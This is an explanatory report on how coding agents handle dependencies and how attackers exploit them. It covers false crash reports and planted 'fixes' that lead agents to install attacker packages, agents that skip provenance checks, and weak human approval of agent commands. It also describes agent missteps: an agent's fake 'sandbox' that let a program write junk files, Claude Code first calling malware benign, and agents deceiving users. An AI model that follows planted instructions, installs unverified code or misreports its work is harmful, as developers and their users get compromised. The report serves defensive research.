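The best available comparison between agents and people covers which package versions they choose. In *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes in 2,807 popular GitHub projects. For each package that an agent or a person added or updated, they checked whether the chosen version had a flaw already public at the time.

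| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Packages added or updated | 37,574 | 40,110 |
| Versions with a known flaw | 924 (2.46%) | 659 (1.64%) |
| Patched version already available | 86.6% of the flawed choices | 83.3% of the flawed choices |
| Major upgrade needed to fix the flaw | 36.8% of the flawed choices | 12.9% of the flawed choices |
| Changes that removed a known flaw | 826 | 1,975 |

Agents chose a vulnerable version about one and a half times as often as people, although both did so rarely. The agents' choices were also harder to fix because they more often needed a major upgrade, which a team may put off because it often requires changes to the project's own code. However, a larger share of the flaws that people introduced were critical (23%, compared with 12% for agents).

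Agents introduced 98 more vulnerable dependencies than they fixed, while people fixed 1,316 more than they introduced. This gap is weak evidence of a difference in skill because the two groups were probably doing different work. A person's contribution contained nearly ten dependency changes on average, compared with fewer than two for an agent's. Singla and colleagues say they don't know whether the tasks were comparable.

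Bagmar and Saraf say their result explains these figures, but the two studies measure different decisions. In their test, the agent failed to object to a vulnerable version that the project had already specified, whereas in the GitHub data the agent changed the dependencies itself.

Agents more likely make bad choices because models repeat old version numbers from their training data. In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models 1,000 Python tasks from Stack Overflow and asked for version numbers along with the code. Depending on the model, 37% to 56% of the answers that gave version numbers included at least one version with a known flaw. Most of those flaws were public before the model's training data ended, so the data could have included them. All ten models tended to choose the same small group of risky versions, which suggests that they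 learned them from similar material.

Those rates are much higher than the 2.46% for agents on GitHub, but they count tasks instead of single packages, and the models had to answer without looking anything up. Agents can avoid the problem by letting an installer choose the version. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 tasks that required a feature but didn't mention any package. Opus specified an outdated version in 29% of the runs in which it used the expected package, and DeepSeek did so in 39%.

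Whether the agents chose outdated versions depended almost entirely on how they added the package. With PyPI and npm, neither agent specified an outdated version in any run, mostly because they used commands that look up the newest release. GitHub Actions, a service for automating builds, has no such command. Both agents wrote its version numbers from memory, and every one was out of date.

An outdated version isn't necessarily vulnerable, and Sharma and colleagues did not count how many were. The newest version can also be unsafe. The ChainDrop worm began with a malicious release of keyv, and an agent that always took the newest release would have installed it.

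### Later tests with newer models

Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since Bagmar and Saraf collected their data. Nobody appears to have repeated the twelve scenarios with those models, but later studies have tested related behaviour.

Software projects can publish evidence that a package is authentic, such as a digital signature or a signed record of how they built it. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) added such evidence to copies of six scientific software projects and asked agents to install them. Shan registered the plan before the first trial and scored the agents from logs of the files they opened and the commands they ran. The agents opened the evidence before installing in only 9 of 1,920 trials. They never ran a command to verify it, so they would not have detected a forged signature.

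More capable models did no better in a smaller set of trials, where Claude Fable 5 opened the evidence in none of 50 trials and GPT-5.6 in none of 72. Half of the main trials used a harness that required approval before every command, which made no measurable difference. However, a script granted every request, so the study doesn't show what a cautious person would have done. There were also too few positive cases to detect a small effect.

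Shan's results are strong evidence that agents don't look for proof of authenticity unprompted, but they don't directly show how often an attack would succeed. None of the projects contained malicious code. The agents installed from a copy already on the machine, and the containers had no internet access, which limited what an agent could check. Bagmar and Saraf's agents sometimes reacted to signs of danger, such as an unfamiliar server, whereas Shan measured whether agents looked for signs of safety.

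Newer models did better overall in Feng and colleagues' October study, which included attacks. In Claude Code, Opus 4.6 caused harm on 53% of the eligible tasks and Opus 4.8 on 21%. Unsafe dependencies remained the hardest for agents to avoid of the nine kinds of risk tested. In one example, Opus 4.8 restored an old version of a package and confirmed that it worked, but never checked whether it met the project's security requirements.

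An agent's attempt to check a program can also do damage. In another task, an agent had to rename files with a program that came with a skill. It suspected the program, so it tried it on copies of the files in a separate folder. The agent called this folder a "sandbox", but it didn't restrict what the program could do. The agent then rejected the program and renamed the files itself, but the program had already written ten junk files to the real project.

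## Whether the developer would notice

If an agent accepts a fake fix, the developer may still stop it by refusing the command or interrupting the agent. Most developers keep some watch. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about oversight, 69.2% said they step in while the agent works, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 40.2% let the agent run with little active monitoring (respondents could choose more than one answer). Whether this oversight would catch a fake fix depends on what developers look for and what the harness shows them.

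### Four things a developer may be trusting

A developer who trusts a coding agent may be trusting any of four things:

- its competence, meaning that it can find the cause of a failure and repair it
- its loyalty to the task, meaning that it is trying to do what the developer asked and nothing else
- the honesty of what it read, such as error messages, project files and web pages
- its report that the job is done.

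A fake fix can fool a capable, loyal agent because only the information it receives has to be false. In the Sentry attack, the agent could follow a technical report and worked on the bug it had been given, but the report was false. Barak Sternberg, a researcher at Tenet, told TechSpective that the agent treats the planted fix as the result of its own investigation, so it doesn't apply an instruction to distrust outside data. That is an interpretation, but it would explain why a loyal agent can do an attacker's work without any sign of reluctance. The agent may even be right when it reports that the error is gone, because the attacker's package can remove it.

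Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* makes a similar distinction. It lists four reasons an agent might do something dangerous: it takes too much initiative, makes an honest mistake, follows planted instructions, or pursues a goal of its own. An honest mistake is a failure of competence, while taking too much initiative and pursuing its own goal are failures of loyalty. Of the four, only following planted instructions depends on what the agent has read.

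Developers mostly seem to doubt the agent's competence and its reports. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026). Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust was falling while use was rising. Salerno and colleagues found that 62.6% of the practitioners they surveyed sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Developers have reason to doubt this, since *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) reports that agents can deceive their users even with no attacker involved.

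These doubts lead developers to check whether the software works, but a well-made fake fix passes that check. One interviewee described working under a tight deadline: "later I test it, it worked, ship it".

### Careful with code, less careful with commands

Many developers read an agent's code closely but not the commands it runs. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

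Reviewing the code is a poor defence against a malicious package because the package can do its damage during installation. The code change may show only one new line in a dependency file, or nothing at all if the agent installed the package just to try it. Only 20% of the respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions, so many of the others would have trouble finding out later what had run.

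Developers also tend to intervene for reasons that a fake fix would not give them. In the same survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. An agent that installs a package to clear an error appears to be heading in the right direction.

Knowing about the danger doesn't seem to help much. Among developers who were aware of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Developers who have heard of incidents may watch the agent's output instead of reading each request, and approving a familiar command at a glance can be reasonable, so the gap doesn't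 show that awareness makes people careless.

### Inattentive approval

Approval can fail because the developer doesn't properly read a command whose text shows the danger (inattentive approval), or because the text doesn't show the danger, so even a careful reader learns little (uninformative approval).

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, but they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The 97% is weak evidence of inattention by itself, since most commands are safe and deserve approval. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after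 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a developer on a real project, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing manual approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The exact figure for the testers may not apply to ordinary work, but low stakes don't easily explain why they did worse as they saw more prompts.

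Developers describe themselves as more careful than that. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after finding that the requests were all similar.

People stop checking automated systems closely when other tasks compete for their attention, according to a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. This happens to experts as well as beginners. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws on that review for its own study of approval. Coding agents encourage divided attention because developers can use the time they save to do something else. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in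 production* usually keeps three or four sessions open at once and checks on them when needed.

Experienced users may be supervising agents by interrupting them instead of approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's steps they interrupt rises from about 5% to about 9%. Interrupting is a sensible way to catch an agent that has chosen a bad design, but it is much less useful against install-time code, which can finish running before anyone reacts.

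One experiment gives little support for having agents ask for approval less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day that included seven actions nobody had requested. The agent asked some participants to approve each action. Others first wrote rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

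The people with rules saw about 11 prompts, compared with 18 in the other group, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions until a prompt appeared. People approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The two groups differed in more than the number of prompts, and neither consisted of developers, so the experiment cannot show that fewer prompts cause worse decisions. It does show that people who keep control of a decision can still approve an action they didn't request.

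### Uninformative approval

The prompt for the short setup command in the 0DIN demonstration is uninformative. So is the prompt for an ordinary installation, because the command gives a package's name but not its code.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the content of a prompt matters by asking 80 volunteers to review actions proposed by an office agent. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt and made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe actions. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asked to send the auditor report.csv, a harmless-looking file that it had filled with the raw invoices several steps earlier.

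| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

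Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Rearranging the same facts may have helped further, but with 20 people per group, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. The volunteers were probably more alert than a working developer, since half of the actions they saw were unsafe. Even so, those who saw the short description approved more than half of the unsafe actions.

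A fake fix can be harder to judge than anything in this experiment, where the full log contained all the evidence the volunteers needed. The log of a coding session would not show what is inside a package nobody has opened, or what a remote server will send when a script contacts it.

As a rule of thumb, developers ask whether a request fits the task. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that did not fit, and 63.6% looked more closely at one they did not expect. This test works well for catching an agent that has strayed from its task, but poorly for catching a fake fix, which the attacker writes to look like the next step of the repair.

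### Which of the two limits the result

Suppose a share *s* of bad commands can be recognized as bad from their text, and the reviewer catches each of those with probability *p*. If the reviewer has only the text to go on, they will catch at most *p* × *s* of all bad commands.

| | *s* = 10% | *s* = 50% | *s* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* = 5% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| *p* = 14% | 1.4% | 7% | 12.6% |
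| *p* = 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| *p* = 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

The result cannot exceed the smaller of the two numbers. Anthropic's experiment estimates *p*, because its commands were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them. The first two rows correspond roughly to its testers after 50 prompts and overall. When *p* is 14%, attention is the tighter limit unless fewer than about one in seven bad commands is recognizable as dangerous when read. Better prompts alone would still leave at least 86% of bad commands uncaught.

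There seems to be no measurement of *s* for fake fixes, and an average might not mean much, because the attacker chooses the command. A careless attacker may use a misspelled package name or a strange web address, but a careful one can bring *s* close to zero with a plausible name or a bland setup command. Telling developers to read more carefully would achieve very little against the careful attacker.

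The two numbers also affect each other. At the median times Hossain and colleagues measured, 100 approvals would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the prompt that showed consequences. A harness that explained every command in full would raise *s*, but might tire developers enough to lower *p*. It makes more sense to save the long explanation for commands that run unfamiliar code.

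### Whether a person working alone would do better

People also paste commands from websites and install packages without reading the code. If they would have run the same fake fix themselves, the agent has not made them less safe. This objection is serious, and no controlled experiment appears to have tested it by giving the same fake fixes to agents and to developers working alone.

Some evidence favours the agents. The agents that Bagmar and Saraf tested almost never fell for an obvious misspelling, a mistake people make when typing. Agents also seem reluctant to add packages. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) found new dependencies in only 1.3% of the code changes that agents proposed, and 75% of those dependencies came with a version constraint. However, a proposed change would not show a package that the agent installed and then abandoned.

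In a GitHub comparison, Singla and colleagues found that agents chose package versions with known flaws more often than people did. This is weak evidence about who would fall for an attacker's package, because the flawed versions came from real packages rather than fake ones.

People who work through an agent notice very little. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people secretly compromised agents and asked them to complete realistic tasks. With only a general warning at the start, participants noticed something unusual in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted the work raised this to 25%. In one task, the agent recommended a malicious Python package for a new function. None of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the other participants.

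Li and colleagues argue that expertise can make people more vulnerable, but the groups were small and the overall difference between them (6.8% versus 9.6%) could easily be chance. Their explanation of the general result is more persuasive. They suggest that people who have delegated a task check whether it is done, rather than whether it is safe, as they would with an unexpected email. But the study had no group that worked without an agent, so it cannot show how much of the failure is due to delegation.

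A developer who pastes a command from a web page has at least chosen the page and seen whether the command came from an official manual or an anonymous comment. When an agent proposes the same command, the developer may see only the agent's summary of the source, and Choi and colleagues showed that an attacker can falsify that summary.

The pause before pressing enter may protect developers less than it seems to. Anthropic's testers had a pause at every prompt, and most still approved the dangerous command. However, they were judging a command that someone else had proposed. People may think harder about one they have looked up themselves, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

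Speed and scale are better reasons for concern, because they matter even if an agent is no easier to fool than a person. Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If an agent makes ten times as many repairs as its user would have made alone, and is just as likely to be fooled on each one, it will cause ten times as many compromises. Many developers also use the same few models, so a message that fools one agent has a good chance of fooling others, whereas people vary more in what fools them.

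## How earlier supply-chain compromises compare

Attackers were getting code onto developers' machines long before coding agents began fixing errors. Their victims trusted a name, a source, a maintainer or a signature that an outsider had imitated or taken over. No agent chose the malicious code in the cases below, so none of them fully meets the delegation premise. They are better evidence about outside authorship, execution and the lack of a timely check, and they also show what stopped the attacks.

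### Trust in a name

Between November 2015 and January 2016, Nikolai Tschacher, a student at the University of Hamburg, uploaded 214 packages to PyPI, npm and the Ruby registry under names that people might type by mistake. Each contained harmless code that ran during installation and reported back. Help Net Security's *How programmers can be tricked into running bad code* reports that the code ran 45,334 times on 17,289 computers, and that about half of the confirmed installations had administrative rights.

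Bagmar and Saraf report that the experiment led to 45,334 installations in two weeks, but it lasted nearly three months, and the figure counts how many times the code ran. Python's installer ran the code twice per installation, so the number of computers is the better measure.

Tschacher's most successful packages used the names of real modules, not misspellings. The one with the most installations was urllib2, the name of a module that older versions of Python include. Another, bs4, is the import name of the Beautiful Soup library, which PyPI lists as beautifulsoup4. People who installed these had correctly typed a name they knew from code but wrongly assumed it was also the registry name.

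In the experiment, as in the argument about agents, an outsider wrote the package, installing it ran code, and nothing stopped it. But nobody had recommended the packages, so the people who installed them were not deferring to anyone's advice.

### Trust in a source

In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan used dependency confusion to run code inside more than 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Tesla. He needed the names of their internal packages, which he found in leaked dependency files, public code and error messages, according to Nesbitt. Sonatype's *Dependency Hijacking Attack Hits Over 35 Tech Companies* notes that the companies' systems received the fake packages automatically. The installer chose between two sources by its own rule, so no employee had to misread or mistype anything. The companies paid Birsan more than $130,000 in rewards (Willison, 2021).

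An attacker used the same weakness against PyTorch in December 2022. PyTorch's nightly builds (daily test versions) depended on a package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own server. The attacker registered the same name on PyPI, and pip installed the attacker's copy instead. According to PyTorch, the malicious copy could send out the contents of a user's SSH folder and up to 1,000 files from the home folder.

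PyTorch warned everyone who had installed the Linux nightly build with pip from December 25 to December 30, but did not say how many victims there were. The malicious program ran only when other code loaded the package containing it, which PyTorch did not do by default, so there were probably far fewer thefts than installations.

These two cases come closest to the delegation premise, because developers had let a program choose the package. That program could only compare sources by a fixed rule. A coding agent can check why a familiar package is coming from an unfamiliar server, and some of the agents Bagmar and Saraf tested did so.

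### Trust in a maintainer

The npm package event-stream had about two million downloads a week in 2018, according to Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident*. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer did much work on it and agreed when a stranger offered to take over. The new maintainer then added a dependency that contained hidden code.

That code worked only inside Copay, an application for storing cryptocurrency, according to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018). When a Copay developer built a release, the code inserted itself into the application. On customers' devices, it then looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 Bitcoin Cash and stole their keys. Copay's developers first said that no public release contained the code, then confirmed that several did. There were therefore far fewer victims than the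 package's two million weekly downloads would suggest, but the case shows how an attacker can reach a developer's customers through the developer's machine.

The attack on XZ Utils, compression tools that many Linux systems include, took much more patience. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for over two years and became a maintainer. Other accounts, probably fake, had pressed the original maintainer to give up some control. In February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that let the attacker run commands on certain Linux machines without logging in.

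A bug in the backdoor led to the closest thing to a fake fix in any of these maintainer attacks. Valgrind, a tool that finds memory errors in running programs, began reporting an error in the new version. The people who package software for Fedora, a version of Linux, asked Jia Tan to fix it. Jia Tan published a supposed fix that was only a distraction, then changed the hidden files to make the error go away.

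Fedora's own temporary repair worked better. Jones (2024), one of the engineers involved, explains that they turned off the feature the error pointed to, which also happened to disable the backdoor. Fedora 40 was already in beta, so it kept this repair. Fedora 41 took Jia Tan's new release and turned the feature back on. Jones thinks that even days of inspection would probably not have exposed the backdoor, so it was reasonable to defer to the maintainer. An agent with the same bug report would also have had good reason to install the new release.

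In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a computer-vision package with 8.9 million monthly downloads, without becoming maintainers. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that they first got malicious code into the project's automated build system on GitHub and later used the project's PyPI publishing token. Four malicious versions reached PyPI. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) found that these versions installed a program that mined cryptocurrency on the victim's computer, and that they were available for more than 12 hours.

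Bagmar and Saraf trace the entry point to a proposed change that was presented as a documentation edit. Build systems can have a weakness much like indirect prompt injection. They should treat text such as the title of a proposed change as information, but a badly written build system may run part of it as a command. In a later report, PyPI warns that attackers have used such text to get commands into build systems.

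### LiteLLM and the agent that investigated it

The LiteLLM compromise of March 24, 2026 also began with a stolen publishing token. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the theft to a compromise of Trivy, a security scanner. The malicious releases were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching whatever version was newest.

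The company FutureSearch reported a lower count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes (Willison, 2026). The two counts imply similar rates, about 780 downloads a minute for PyPI's and 1,000 for FutureSearch's, so most of the gap comes from the period covered. PyPI's period is more credible, because FutureSearch's timeline shows that an engineer downloaded a malicious release 66 minutes after its upload. Neither count measures how many people were affected, because automated systems make many of the downloads.

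That engineer's laptop was one of the first machines compromised. Six minutes after the upload, the code editor Cursor started an MCP server on it, and the tool that launched the server automatically downloaded the newest version of LiteLLM. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* stresses that nobody had tricked a language model. The engineer's main project was unaffected because it required an older version.

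The litellm 1.82.8 release was a prebuilt package, but it included a file that Python runs every time it starts. The file searched for passwords and keys. It also started another copy of Python, which ran the file again, and this repeated until about 11,000 processes brought a laptop to a halt. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) calls this a bug in the malware.

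After restarting, the engineer asked Claude Code what had happened. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the session:

1. Claude Code said that the strange encoded commands were "not malware" and were a normal way for developer tools to pass code to Python. It suspected a runaway loop and suggested a limit on the number of processes.
2. The engineer supplied the first few characters of the encoded code from a photograph of the screen. Claude Code decoded them and became more confident that one of its own sessions had got stuck.
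3. Asked to keep looking, it blamed an update to Cursor.
4. A search of the installed packages then found the malicious file, 27 minutes after the investigation began.

The agent then worked out what the code stole, confirmed in an isolated container that PyPI was still distributing it, and gave the engineer the address of PyPI's security team. FutureSearch published a warning 70 minutes after the upload. The engineer, who had no training in security research, says they would never have found the package alone, but suggests asking Claude a second time when it says everything is fine.

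The suggested limit on processes is the most worrying detail, because it would have left the malware in place and might have suppressed the one symptom that revealed it. This is a single session, and it became public because the engineer doubted the first three answers. A developer who accepted the first answer would not have known there was an attack to report, so nobody knows how often that happens.

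### Trust in a signed update

In 2020 attackers put a backdoor into official updates of Orion, SolarWinds' network-monitoring software. An analysis published by Google Cloud found that several of these updates carried the company's valid digital signature and came from its own website. SolarWinds told regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers may have installed the updates, according to the security company Duo. That figure does not show how many networks the attackers went on to explore.

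A customer who checked the update's signature would have confirmed that it came from SolarWinds and still installed the backdoor. The tampered LiteLLM releases pose the same problem for agents.

### Fake fixes aimed at people

The closest parallels to giving an agent a fake fix are cases where attackers offered fake fixes to people. In May 2024, a user of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, recommended a package called pytoileur to people who had asked for help. Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* found that the package contained malware and had nothing to do with their questions. It was downloaded at least 264 times almost overnight, according to IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024), though some of those downloads may have come from automated scanners.

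Attackers put more effort into another campaign that year, described in TechRadar's *Python Q&A site StackExchange hijacked to spread malware disguised as answers*. They first uploaded harmless packages to build a reputation. A little over a week later, they released malicious versions and promoted them on Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. The packages' history would have reassured someone who checked it.

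Attackers have also replied to bug reports on GitHub with a link to a file that supposedly fixes the problem but steals passwords. The person who reported the bug is waiting for an answer, so a quick reply with a download can look like help from the project.

"ClickFix" pages invent both an error and its fix. A visitor sees a message that something has gone wrong, such as a failed browser check, with instructions to fix it by pasting a command into their own computer and running it. Often the page has already copied the command to the clipboard, so the visitor may never read it. The browser might warn about a suspicious download, but it does not inspect what someone pastes into another program.

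Every premise except delegation holds for these attacks. They are good evidence that people, like language models, defer to plausible fixes, and that attackers found this worth exploiting in people first.

| Case | What victims trusted | Who or what the attack deceived | What ran | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tschacher, 2015–16 | A package name | People choosing a name | A harmless report to the researcher | The researcher published it |
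| Birsan, 2021 | A package source | Installers | Harmless test code | The researcher told the companies |
| torchtriton, 2022 | A package source | Installers | A program that copied keys and files | Not stated by PyTorch |
| event-stream, 2018 | A maintainer | The previous maintainer | Code that stole cryptocurrency keys | An unexpected warning |
| XZ Utils, 2024 | A maintainer | The original maintainer and Linux packagers | A backdoor for remote commands | Slow logins and memory errors |
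| Ultralytics, 2024 | A publisher | The project's build system | A cryptocurrency miner | Heavy processor use and mismatched code |
| LiteLLM, 2026 | A publisher | PyPI, which accepted a stolen token | Code that stole credentials | A crash caused by the malware's own bug |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A signed update | Customers | A backdoor | A victim's investigation of its own breach |
| pytoileur, 2024 | An answer to a question | People looking for help | Malware that stole cryptocurrency | Security researchers |

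### Where the parallel holds

In most of these cases, people who trusted a known party ended up relying on an unknown one, and nobody checked the change. Users of event-stream trusted Tarr and kept installing the package after he handed it to a stranger. PyTorch's users trusted PyTorch, whose instructions sent their installer to a registry where anyone could take the name of a PyTorch dependency. Agentjacking involves a similar chain of trust, from the developer through the agent and Sentry to whoever wrote the error report.

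Everyone in a software supply chain can behave sensibly and still pass on an attacker's code. Tarr gave a popular but neglected package to someone who offered to maintain it, and Fedora's packagers reported a bug to the person responsible for fixing it. Caution did not reliably protect these experienced people, which is a reason to doubt that making agents more cautious would fully solve the problem.

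### Where it fails

An attacker can test an attack on an agent much more reliably than on a person. Someone who posts a malicious Stack Overflow answer, for example, has no copies of the target developer to try it on first. Bagmar and Saraf ran eight of their attacks ten times on each of nine pairings of harness and model. In 56 of the 72 combinations, all ten runs ended the same way. By their figures, the agent caught the attack every time in 33 combinations and missed it every time in 23. An attacker who pays for the same products can therefore test texts privately, discard those the agent always catches, and use those it always misses.

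The same consistency can also help defenders. If a company changes its model to refuse a particular attack, every user of the new version may benefit at once, whereas warnings to people spread slowly and many ignore them. The exact counts depend on which attacks the researchers chose, and a real project would differ from the attacker's test copy. Still, a low average success rate is less reassuring when attackers can test first.

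Agents also read material that no person would open, such as long logs, dependency files with hundreds of lines, and comments on old bug reports. The pytoileur answer could work only if someone with a problem found the page and believed it. A false crash report can sit among hundreds of others until an agent fetches them all. An attacker who targets agents may only need to put the text where an agent will read it during its task, without having to attract a person's attention.

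Misspelled names work less well on agents than on people. The agents in Bagmar and Saraf's study caught nearly every obvious misspelling, so much of Tschacher's list would probably fail against them. Agents may not do as well against Tschacher's most successful names. An old program that loads urllib2 fails on current versions of Python with a missing-module error, and an agent that copied the name into an install command would repeat the mistake that people made in 2016. An agent that knows Python well should update the program instead. Slopsquatting adds names that people would have had no reason to type.

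### Whether similar luck would stop an attack on an agent

Several of the earlier attacks ended because the malicious code did something odd and a curious person investigated. The programmer Wayne recounts that the malicious code in event-stream used an outdated function, which produced a warning that someone eventually traced. According to the security company Snyk, the code had gone undetected for two and a half months.

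Over several weeks, Freund noticed that logins used too much processor time and that Valgrind reported errors, as described in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund, who was not a security researcher, kept looking and found the backdoor before most Linux systems had adopted the affected versions. *Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) describes how one Ultralytics user reported that the processor was running at 100%, and others saw that the code on PyPI did not match the code on GitHub.

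SolarWinds is a partial exception, because finding the backdoor took professional skill more than luck. Cisco Talos reports that the security company FireEye found it while investigating the theft of its own tools. By then, months had passed since the first infected updates.

These cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because the list cannot include attacks that nobody noticed. The attacks with obvious signs, such as a cryptocurrency miner or a crashing laptop, lasted only hours, while the backdoors designed to stay hidden lasted weeks or months.

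Developers now give agents problems like unexplained warnings, slow programs and crashes. An agent asked to remove event-stream's warning might have suppressed it or replaced the outdated function, and either would have counted as success. An agent asked about a slow login might not have known that logins used to be faster, unless someone had kept a record. If the agent works in a temporary cloud environment, the developer's laptop doesn't slow down. Agents can investigate problems as well as fix them, but in the LiteLLM session the agent kept investigating because a person found its explanations unconvincing.

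Fake fixes may also reach fewer people who could report them. A compromised release of a popular package reaches thousands of people, and one alert user can protect the rest by reporting it. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, the first 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A fake fix can instead point to a new package that only a few victims will install. PyPI gains 700–800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside researchers to scan them.

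Agents could make some security checks much easier. In the Ultralytics, LiteLLM and XZ attacks, the published package contained something missing from the project's public source code. Few people have the patience to compare the two before installing, but an agent could often do it in minutes. Claude Code made that comparison for LiteLLM once the engineer asked where the malicious file had come from. But in Shan's trials, agents almost never looked at the evidence of a package's origin when nobody had asked them to.

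## What attackers have done so far

Criminals and state-backed groups have begun to target coding agents with supply-chain attacks, but no public case clearly shows an agent running a criminal's fake fix for an error. The clear successes have come from researchers. Tenet's false crash reports worked on agents in real organisations, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes another demonstration, from August 2026. Researchers examined llms.txt files, which websites publish to guide language models, and found references on 120 domains that nobody had claimed. A criminal could have claimed them and supplied malware. In the researchers' tests, agents inside corporate networks installed unclaimed code.

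Real attacks have varied widely in how much they relied on the agent's judgement. Some attackers had to persuade an agent to install something. Others planted commands that ran automatically or tampered with the agent's own software.

### Packages and texts written to persuade an agent

In April 2026 the security company ReversingLabs reported a campaign it calls PromptMink. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) explains that the attackers published packages in two layers. The bait packages offered useful functions for cryptocurrency software and contained no malicious code. Each one depended on many popular packages and a few malicious ones from the second layer. When npm removed one of the malicious packages on October 7, 2025, the attackers published the same code under a new name that day and updated a bait package to use it, so the bait package kept whatever reputation it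 had built up.

With this design, an agent that read a bait package's code before installing it, as Opus sometimes did in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, would have found nothing wrong unless it also read the dependencies. From February 2026, the attackers moved the malicious code into executable files, which a language model can't easily read.

Early versions of the malware stole files that often contain passwords and keys. Later versions could also copy whole projects and let the attackers log in to the machine. The code that stole files was in functions that a program would call in normal use, so skipping install scripts, as npm now does by default, would not have stopped it.

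Pezo counted more than 300 versions of 60 packages over seven months, but gives no number of victims. The evidence that the attackers were after agents is indirect. They published a great many packages, with documentation that boasted of how well each one did its job, and Pezo infers that they may have written it for agents looking for a perfect match. Two cases support this:

- In January 2026 a bot on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, wrote that it had created a cryptocurrency token and that one of the bait packages had a function it needed.
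- On February 28 a code change co-authored by Claude Opus added the same package to an automated trading program, apparently built for a programming competition.

The co-author label means Claude helped make the change, but it doesn't show who chose the package. If the developer named it, the attack did not depend on the agent's judgement. Neither case is known to have begun with an error. Pezo also writes that the packages have deceived agents more successfully than they have deceived people, but gives no figures for either group. ReversingLabs sells package scanning for coding agents, so it has a commercial reason to stress the campaign's effect on agents.

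Pezo blames Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. The evidence includes the focus on cryptocurrency, the choice of web host, the attackers' server layout and overlaps with earlier campaigns. Many criminals want cryptocurrency and anyone can use the same web host, so the attribution depends mostly on the server layout and the overlaps.

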